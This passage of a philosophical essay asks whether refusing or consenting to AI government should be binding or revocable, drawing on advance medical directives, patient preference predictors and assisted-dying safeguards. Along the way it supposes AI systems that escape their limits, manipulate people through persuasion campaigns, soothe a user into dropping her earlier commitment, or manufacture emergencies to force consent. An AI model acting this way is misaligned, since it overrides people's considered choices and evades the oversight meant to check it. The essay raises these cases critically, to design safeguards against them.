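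Before asking people whether they want to move, AI systems should influence their thinking as little as possible and undo any earlier manipulation. Ideally, kh writes, one would ask the person as they were before AGI. This would exclude the AI's persuasion, but also everything the sister had learned by watching it govern. Unless she had recorded her wishes before AGI, an AI would have to reconstruct what her earlier self would have said.

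In one of the post's variants, the ban could last 100 or 1,000 years, after which people who had thought about AI for longer could decide again. A shorter ban would also be easier to define. In another variant, each person could branch into two copies, one of which moves while the other stays in the world with AI. The sister could then take both options, but each copy would still have only one life, and the copy without AI might come to envy the other.

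There could also be many such galaxies with different rules. Some might let AIs prevent unwanted deaths or provide better science textbooks, although kh worries that every addition would take people further from a life that AI had not shaped. One reader feared that humanity would split into millions of groups according to how much contact with AI each person wanted.

kh roughly estimates that there are about ten reachable galaxies for every living person, so one galaxy for everyone who wanted to leave would be a modest request. The larger obstacle is that AI developers, in kh's view, will probably create systems that disempower humanity, so kh does not expect the option to survive if an AI rapidly improves itself. The proposal is mainly meant to make people who trust such an AI imagine it carrying out a precise and humane task for an extremely long time.

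The AI that enforced the ban would probably have to stay more capable than the people in the galaxy forever. The sister would have refused to live under one superintelligence but would still depend on another with a narrower job. By Pettit's definition, the enforcing AI could dominate her even if it never did anything except stop people from building AGI.

Someone might also fear that the enforcing AI would develop other interests and take most of the galaxy's resources. In reply, kh says that this fear is hard to reconcile with confidence that a self-improving AI would be good for humanity. This is a fair reply to people who have that confidence, but it would not reassure the sister, who may have refused AI government because she lacked it.

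### Would an AI keep the commitment better than people?

There is a reasonable case for using an AI as the enforcer. Most of the professionals who dealt with Jessica did not use her document to plan her treatment. An AI could find every directive immediately and apply it the same way at any hour, and it would not give in if a friend cried. The sister's friends will also die, and few human institutions could credibly promise to enforce anything for 1,000 years.

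Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence keep to limits that it could escape. Rost describes several reasons an AI might stay within its limits. It might value accepting them, but ensuring that it did would mean solving the alignment problem of giving an AI the right goals. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. It could be too weak to escape, but then it would not be the superintelligence that Rost is considering. Rost also leaves open the possibility that the AI might choose to accept limits because it needs people's trust to govern well.

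Some people have given up great power on time. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis, which he ended within sixteen days before immediately resigning. Roman dictators had a six-month limit and lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them if they did not. An AI might have Cincinnatus's character, but it would not necessarily face the same pressure to step down.

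An AI could also defeat a commitment without openly breaking it. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore this and help her order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her earlier self.

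Even perfect obedience would be dangerous if the instructions were incomplete. Odysseus's order, for example, did not tell the crew what to do if the ship began to sink. Someone has to work out what he intended in situations the order did not cover.

### Interpreting the earlier choice

Advance directives often fail to address the situation that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes. The sister's document might say only that she refuses to live under AI government. Ten years later, her town might hire the neighbouring AI to run its water supply, or the only surgeon who could save her might take instructions from it. It would be unclear whether she had refused either arrangement.

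The ban on AGI would raise similar questions. If people gradually added machine parts to their brains until the machines did most of the thinking, someone would have to decide whether this broke the ban. The proposal leaves many such decisions to the AI that enforces it, so the sister's guardian would also decide how far its own powers extended.

When a medical directive does not cover a situation, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that relatives guess correctly only slightly more often than chance when the best treatment is unclear. Researchers have therefore proposed using software to help.

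*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* says the idea of predicting a patient's wishes from survey data dates to 2007 and that Annette Rid and David Wendler first formally proposed it in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about their treatment preferences, then using characteristics such as age and religion to predict what a patient would want. Critics objected that this would base decisions on a patient's similarity to other people rather than on her own values.

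Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4. Developers would fine-tune (further train) a language model on material such as a person's emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide, and how strong and certain these preferences were.

In one example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most women like her would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would want it.

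### How well the predictors work

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to test a simpler kind of predictor, which judged whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Its accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and all three versions, including one that used only demographic data, did better than the participants' partners. This is encouraging, but it concerns one familiar medical question, and nobody has comparable data on how people feel after ten years of AI government.

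Researchers have also tried to simulate people's views more generally. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that built AI simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's survey answers about 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

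A later test was less encouraging. In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) created "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 preregistered studies, they then asked both the people and their twins new questions on subjects such as politics, privacy and shopping. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.746 for models given only people's demographic details and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.20.

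Peng and colleagues measured correlation across people for each question, whereas the interview study measured it across questions for each person. A model can do well on the interview study's measure by giving the popular answer to each question. It would need to do well on Peng and colleagues' measure to predict how the sister differed from her neighbours.

Language models may also fail to use information they have. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that giving models 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. The examples contained useful information, since a small neural network trained on them reached about 82 per cent accuracy in one version of the task. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that clinical language models differ in their default values and in how much they respond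 to a patient's stated preferences, so the choice of system matters too.

### Objections to prediction

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a P4 is unnecessary if a patient's records already show what she wanted, because doctors and relatives would do better to read the records themselves. If the records do not show this, the P4 will fill the gap with patterns from other people, though its answer may sound just like her. Marchegiani proposes a retrieval system that would find the patient's relevant statements and present them word for word, with their dates and context. Her family and doctors would then decide what the statements meant.

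Quotations would suit the sister better than a prediction, because her friends could check them. But if the AI government ran the search, it might select every hopeful remark she had made about AI and leave out her doubts. Someone independent would need to run or repeat the search.

Checking a prediction is harder because, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, a patient who lacks capacity cannot confirm what she would have wanted and may see things differently if she recovers. They recommend testing predictors on people who can still answer hypothetical questions, and comparing the results with relatives' guesses. The sister still has capacity, so anyone could ask her what she wants. Her friends would need a prediction only if they had already decided that her present answer might not count.

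People's preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about care unpredictably, and warns that a predictor might capture only what the earlier person wanted. A predictor trained on the emails the sister wrote before she refused AI government would probably predict that she would stay outside, while one trained on the emails she had written since might predict that she would join. People who disagreed about which self should decide would then disagree about which emails to include.

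In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues say that a P4 should identify treatments that fit a patient's deeper values, even if she would not actually have chosen them. Their example is a patient who would have refused intravenous medicine only because of a morbid fear of needles. This seems reasonable for someone who cannot speak. But an AI government could use the same reasoning against anyone who refused its rule, by treating the refusal as a fear that did not reflect their deeper values.

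Earp and colleagues want the P4 to be voluntary and to support human decision-makers, not replace them. They worry that people might trust it too much because language models' output can sound confident even when good evidence is lacking, so they suggest reporting how uncertain its predictions are.

People may also care how others work out their preferences, so the sister could state in her refusal that no AI may interpret it, or that only one independent of the AI government may. She could also use an AI before signing, as some commentators on the P4 have suggested for advance directives. The AI could list situations her document did not cover and draft her likely answers, and she could correct its mistakes before anyone had a reason to dispute what she meant.

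## Should refusal and consent be revocable on the same terms?

Suppose an accident leaves both siblings unable to decide about AI government, and others have only the documents the siblings wrote beforehand. Under English law, if the documents were about medical treatment, the sister's refusal would bind her doctors, while the brother's request would be only one factor for his doctors to consider.

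### Why a refusal has more force than a request

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal has the same effect as a refusal the patient makes, with capacity, when the question of treatment arises. Mr Justice Poole, ruling on a disputed document in 2025, noted that doctors may have to follow such a refusal and withhold life-sustaining treatment, regardless of the patient's best interests.

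In *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005), the Court of Appeal explained why a request for treatment binds doctors less than a refusal does. The case concerned a man with a progressive illness who feared that doctors would one day stop feeding him by tube against his wishes. The court said that a doctor who deliberately ended his life this way while he was competent and wanted to live would be guilty of murder. But the duty to feed him came from the doctors' general duty to care for patients, and his wish only reinforced it. A competent patient may refuse even a life-saving blood transfusion, for irrational reasons or none, but he cannot make a doctor give treatment that she considers bad for him. She should, however, offer to arrange a second opinion. The court took the same view of advance directives, which can require doctors to withhold treatment but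 not to provide it.

The Court of Appeal followed this principle in *JJ v Spectrum* (2023), when it refused to declare that a man's healthcare provider had acted unlawfully by not letting him choose his own diet. Gloeckler and colleagues found a generally similar pattern for medical directives in the other jurisdictions they compared.

The law treats refusals and requests differently for two reasons. First, treating someone against her will interferes with her body in a way that leaving her alone does not. Second, a request requires someone else to act, and that person has her own professional judgement.

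The first reason applies fairly well to AI government, since governing people interferes with their lives. The second applies less well, because an AI that offers to govern everyone is already willing to do what the brother asks. But it does apply to the people who would have to enforce a binding choice. A friend or judge could decline the brother's request to keep him under AI government, much as a doctor can.

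None of this supports holding either sibling to a first choice while they can still decide. An English advance refusal has no effect as long as the patient has capacity, and she can cancel it just by saying so. Making one that covers life-sustaining treatment is much harder, because she must put it in writing, state that it applies even if her life is at risk, and sign it before a witness.

She can also cancel it without meaning to. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness whose later conduct is clearly inconsistent with her earlier refusal. When the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy published *When is an advance decision to refuse treatment not binding?*, it was still unclear whether conduct after someone has lost capacity can cancel a refusal. If the same rule covered AI government, the sister might cancel her refusal by regularly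 using the AI's clinics, so she would need to say which dealings with the AI would not cancel it.

Assisted dying is a partial exception to the weakness of advance requests. A Canadian bill would let a person with a diagnosed illness ask in advance for doctors to end her life after she has lost capacity, as Borden Ladner Gervais' *Bill C-41* (2026) explains. She would have to describe the observable signs of illness that she expected to cause her intolerable suffering. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) says this would apply only in provinces and territories that had passed their own laws for it. The bill would permit doctors to act on such a request but not require them to. Canadian law already lets some people near death waive the need to consent again at the end, but the waiver fails if they refuse or resist by words, sounds or gestures, even if they lack capacity. The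 brother's binding consent would not lapse in this way.

### Do yes and no need different standards?

Some rules make it easier to consent than to refuse. In many jurisdictions, adolescents may consent to treatment but cannot always refuse it. The philosopher John Harris called it "palpable nonsense" that anyone could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, since both require the same understanding.

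Lawlor (2016), in *Cake or Death?*, replies that people in this debate are often arguing about different things. He separates six possible asymmetries between consent and refusal, which concern a person's degree of competence, the standard she must meet, whether she has a choice, what doctors may permit, her legal rights, and how carefully others check her competence. The title comes from a comedy routine in which an inquisitor offers people cake or death, where only someone who picks death needs to be checked for understanding the word.

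Lawlor thinks a riskier answer can justify both a higher standard and a more careful check, but he rejects the idea of a choice with only one permitted answer. If doctors have already assessed a patient and would not accept her refusal, they deceive her by asking for her consent. An AI would deceive the brother in the same way if it asked him every year whether he wished to stay but had already decided to ignore a no.

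Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, argues that the test of competence should be stricter for refusing treatment than for accepting it, but leaves open whether refusing takes more competence. Doctors usually offer treatments that are good for their patients, so an incompetent patient who accepts will probably benefit anyway. If she refuses and her doctors mistake her for competent, she will probably lose something valuable.

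The argument depends on that assumption about doctors. Anyone who made the same assumption about AI government would scrutinise people who wanted to leave and accept people who wanted to join with few questions. Someone who thought AI government was usually harmful would do the opposite. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these assumptions, and the AI would have an obvious interest in people accepting the first.

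Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, objects that Douglas counts the harm of respecting an incompetent refusal but neglects the harm of overruling a competent one. Raising the threshold for competence makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely. Pugh would keep the threshold the same for consent and refusal and ask for better evidence when the stakes are high. He discusses Elliot, who agreed to move into a care home, broke his leg, and now tells hospital staff that he won't go back. A psychiatrist might rule out depression, while Elliot's daughter might report that his new wishes contradict everything he used to say. Thorough assessments can therefore reduce both kinds of mistake, but they take time and money and may distress people or make them doubt themselves, so Pugh would reserve them for serious decisions.

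His approach suits the siblings better because it does not assume that AI government is good or bad. Joining forever would call for a thorough assessment, and leaving might too, if the brother would lose treatment that kept him alive. A month's trial of either would need very little assessment.

### The four cases

The best argument for a binding refusal is deterrence. If nothing the sister said could ever count as a yes, the AI would gain nothing from a long campaign to persuade her, and might leave her alone. But she gives up the ability to act on anything she later learns, including that she was wrong. If others wrongly hold her to her refusal, the harm falls on her and on any child who goes without the AI's medicine.

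A **revocable refusal** lets her act on new evidence, and she loses little by waiting for it as long as the offer stays open. Its weakness is that she can be asked again however often she refuses, but may be unable to reverse a single yes. The case for making refusal binding is therefore strongest when joining is permanent. If others release her because of a temporary change of mind, she is again the person most harmed, though people who refused alongside her also lose a neighbour and perhaps some of their confidence.

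The brother might want to make his consent binding for the same reason that Jessica, the woman with bipolar disorder, asked in advance for hospital admission. If he knew that he panicked in emergencies, he might want others to stop him from abandoning a course of treatment halfway through. This supports holding him to his consent for a few weeks, but not for life. He has a much stronger reason to keep his freedom, because the AI would benefit from his staying and would probably also judge his objections. Mistakes would also be hard to detect. Outsiders might know nothing of a man who was wrongly kept under AI government, whereas they can visit a woman who was wrongly kept out of it and hear her complain.

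**Revocable consent** is closest to ordinary medical consent, which a patient with capacity can withdraw at any time. It also gives the AI a reason to govern well, since people can leave if it doesn't. The best argument for limiting it is that other people, such as the brother's children or patients in a medical programme he helps to run, may come to depend on him staying. If he leaves because of a passing change of mind, he may lose his home and his doctors, and the people who depend on him may suffer too.

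### Should leaving be easier than joining?

People who want consent to be easier to withdraw than refusal can point out that consent hands over power. Once the AI governs the brother, it can affect his income, his information and the procedure for leaving. If the sister's refusal is a mistake, she still keeps the powers she had. She may be poorer or sicker, but the AI cannot use her refusal to make it harder for her to change her mind later.

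Others want firmer protection for refusal because a persuasive AI will keep asking. It does not get tired or embarrassed, and it can learn from each failed attempt.

In practice, both arguments support making it easier to leave AI government than to join it, even though one is about freedom to withdraw and the other about resistance to withdrawal. They would conflict only if someone applied the first argument to every change of mind, or the second to the brother's consent.

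Both arguments can fail. If the AI wanted fewer subjects, it might persuade people who are sick or expensive to support to leave, and quick exits would be dangerous. If life outside had become deadly, the sister's refusal might harm her as permanently as any surrender of power. And if slow entry protects her only from persuasion, the wait would be hard to justify when the AI had never tried to influence her. Making exit easier than entry is a reasonable starting rule for an AI that wants more subjects and is hard to escape, but the rule would need revising if either fact changed.

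### Devices between binding and freedom

**Cooling-off periods** either make a person wait before a choice takes effect or let them undo it for a while afterwards. European Union law lets consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. In New York, terminally ill patients who choose assisted dying must wait at least five days before their prescription can be filled, according to CBS News' *Medical Aid in Dying law takes effect in N.Y*. Canada requires at least 90 days between the start of the assessment and the procedure if a person's natural death is not reasonably foreseeable.

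A waiting period filters out impulses that pass before it ends. Five days might be enough for a burst of despair or enthusiasm but would do little against AI persuasion, some of which was still measurable after five to ten months in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Waiting also burdens people who were right the first time. The brother would spend 90 more days under a government he had carefully decided to leave.

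Assisted dying laws use repeated requests to test whether someone gives the same answer on different days. New York requires one written and one spoken request. Jersey's new law requires several requests during the process and lets people withdraw at any time, as Mondaq's *Jersey Assisted Dying Legislation* explains. Oregon normally requires two spoken requests at least 15 days apart, plus a written one.

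Suppose half of passing changes of mind last from one month to the next, and 95 per cent of considered ones do. If the sister had to repeat her request twice, a month apart, 25 per cent of passing changes (0.5²) and about 90 per cent of considered ones (0.95²) would get through. If an AI could talk to her between requests and make 95 per cent of passing changes last each month, about 90 per cent of both kinds would get through, and repeating the request would no longer help tell them apart. Repetition also wears people down, so the brother might give up on his third form even though he still wanted to leave.

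**Expiry with renewal** helps keep people from being bound by choices that no longer suit them. In Austria, a binding advance refusal of treatment stops being binding after eight years unless the patient renews it, but it stays in force if she has lost the capacity to renew. Without that exception, the refusal could stop being binding for the people who most need it. The siblings would need a similar rule, and would have to specify what happens if one of them forgets to renew. A lapsed refusal should leave the sister outside AI government and free to apply, because otherwise she could come under it by missing a deadline.

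Expiry dates can also be postponed. Canada's Parliament excluded people whose only condition is a mental illness from assisted dying, and set the exclusion to end in March 2023. According to the Department of Justice Canada, Parliament postponed that date to 2024 and then to 2027, and Bill C-41 would make the exclusion permanent. Parliament may have had good reasons each time, and an AI might also have good reasons to extend a five-year trial of its government.

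Limits by subject matter keep a general statement from covering things its author never considered. An English advance refusal must specify the treatment, and it doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to think unforeseen circumstances would have changed the patient's decision. The brother could likewise accept AI decisions about transport and tax but not about his medicine or his children. But precise documents leave gaps, and strict rules about form can defeat clear wishes. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance Decisions* (2026) warns that courts may override what seem to be strongly held views because a patient did not follow the required procedure.

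Independent panels can notice pressure or mistakes that a single assessor would miss. In Jersey, two doctors will assess each request, and an oversight body must review it before an assisted death can go ahead. Services will start in September 2027 at the earliest. A bill for England and Wales would have required approval from two doctors and an expert panel. A commissioner, who had to be a former senior judge, would have appointed panel members and handled requests for reconsideration, according to Mondaq's *Assisted Dying Bill Returns To Parliament* (2026). MPs rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270, according to Hits Radio's *MPs reject attempt to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales*, so that design remains untested. Panels are slow and intrusive, and an AI could influence their members too.

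**A trusted person who must agree** knows things a panel can't easily find out, such as how the sister talks when she is frightened. In England, people can appoint attorneys to make health decisions if they lose capacity, and two attorneys appointed jointly must both agree. If someone refuses a treatment in advance and later gives an attorney power over it, the attorney's authority replaces the refusal. But these attorneys have no power while the patient can still decide. A friend who could veto the sister's request while she had capacity would be more like the wife in Parfit's story of the young Russian. The friend could also be wrong, absent or dead when she asked. Friends may also have their own interests. New York doesn't allow anyone who would benefit financially to witness a patient's request, and a similar rule could exclude friends who had received favours from the AI.

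### Three illustrative packages

The three packages below combine these devices. They are invented illustrations, not existing laws or published proposals.

- **Equal terms.** Anyone who wants to join or leave asks once, waits 90 days and asks again.
- **Easy exit.** A person can leave as soon as she says so, and can return without formalities within 90 days. Joining takes three requests over a year without contact with the AI's recruiters, followed by a panel's review of how she reached her decision.
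- **Five-year terms.** Each choice binds for five years and then becomes revocable unless the person renews it. A panel and a friend chosen in advance can release someone early if they both agree.

Suppose each sibling renewed once under the third package. The sister asks to join exactly ten years after she first refused, and the brother asks to leave after seven years. In one version, both have changed their minds after careful thought. In the other, an AI campaign has made the sister enthusiastic. The AI stops the campaign once she has applied, and her enthusiasm will fade six months later. A power failure has put the brother in a panic that will last a month.

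| Request | Equal terms | Easy exit | Five-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister, considered | Joins after 90 days | Joins after a year | Joins at once |
| Sister, passing | Joins after 90 days | Loses interest and stays outside | Joins at once |
| Brother, considered | Leaves after 90 days | Leaves at once | Waits three years unless the panel and his friend agree |
| Brother, passing | Calms down and stays | Leaves, then returns within 90 days | Probably stays |

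Equal terms fail the persuaded sister, despite looking fair, because her enthusiasm lasts longer than the waiting period. Under five-year terms, the siblings' treatment depends on when they happen to ask. She asks on the day her term ends, while he asks two years into his. An AI that knew the dates could also time its campaign for the weeks before her refusal expired.

The easy-exit package eventually gives the right result in all four situations, partly because of the numbers chosen here. If the AI's influence lasted eighteen months, only the panel might stop the sister from joining on a passing change of mind. The package also delays her by a year when her change of mind is well considered, and puts her brother through up to three months of disruption when his is not. His right to return is essential, because without it he would have to go through the year-long entry process to undo one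 bad month, and people might be too afraid of that to leave at all.

### When a decision cannot wait

A waiting period makes sense only if the situation will be much the same when it ends. Suppose the brother asks to leave on 1 March, and the AI is due to connect his brain permanently to its own systems on 1 April. Under equal terms, his 90-day wait would end on 30 May. By then, he might be unable to survive outside or even to want to leave.

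If an advance refusal is disputed, English law lets doctors give life-sustaining treatment, or do what they reasonably believe necessary to prevent a serious deterioration, while they seek a court's decision. The court can later tell them to stop, but it could do nothing for a patient who had died in the meantime. Applying this model to the brother would mean postponing the operation until he had either left or withdrawn his request.

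A temporary measure can itself do harm. A Jehovah's Witness who receives blood while lawyers argue about his directive has already suffered what he wanted to prevent. The sister could make the same objection to being placed under AI government "for now".

Her hard case might arise under the easy-exit package. Suppose she falls ill and will die within three weeks unless the AI treats her, but her application to join will take a year. The best answer would be for the AI to treat her without gaining any other power over her. If it refused, she could join provisionally and keep the right to leave as soon as she recovered. Assisted-dying laws already make similar exceptions to their waiting periods. Oregon lets patients skip the 15-day wait if doctors expect them to die before it ends, and Canada allows its 90-day period to be shortened if the person is about to lose capacity.

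If the AI would treat her only in return for permanent membership, nothing could keep both options open. She could not leave if she joined, and the waiting rule, meant to protect her from a mistake, would let her die. Others should therefore assess her capacity as well as they can in the time available and, if she has it, follow her present answer.

An exception for emergencies would give an AI a reason to create them. It could announce that membership would close on Friday, or withhold a medicine until the sister had only days to decide. The exception should cover only deadlines that come from illness or accident, and an AI that set a deadline itself should have to extend it until her waiting period ended.
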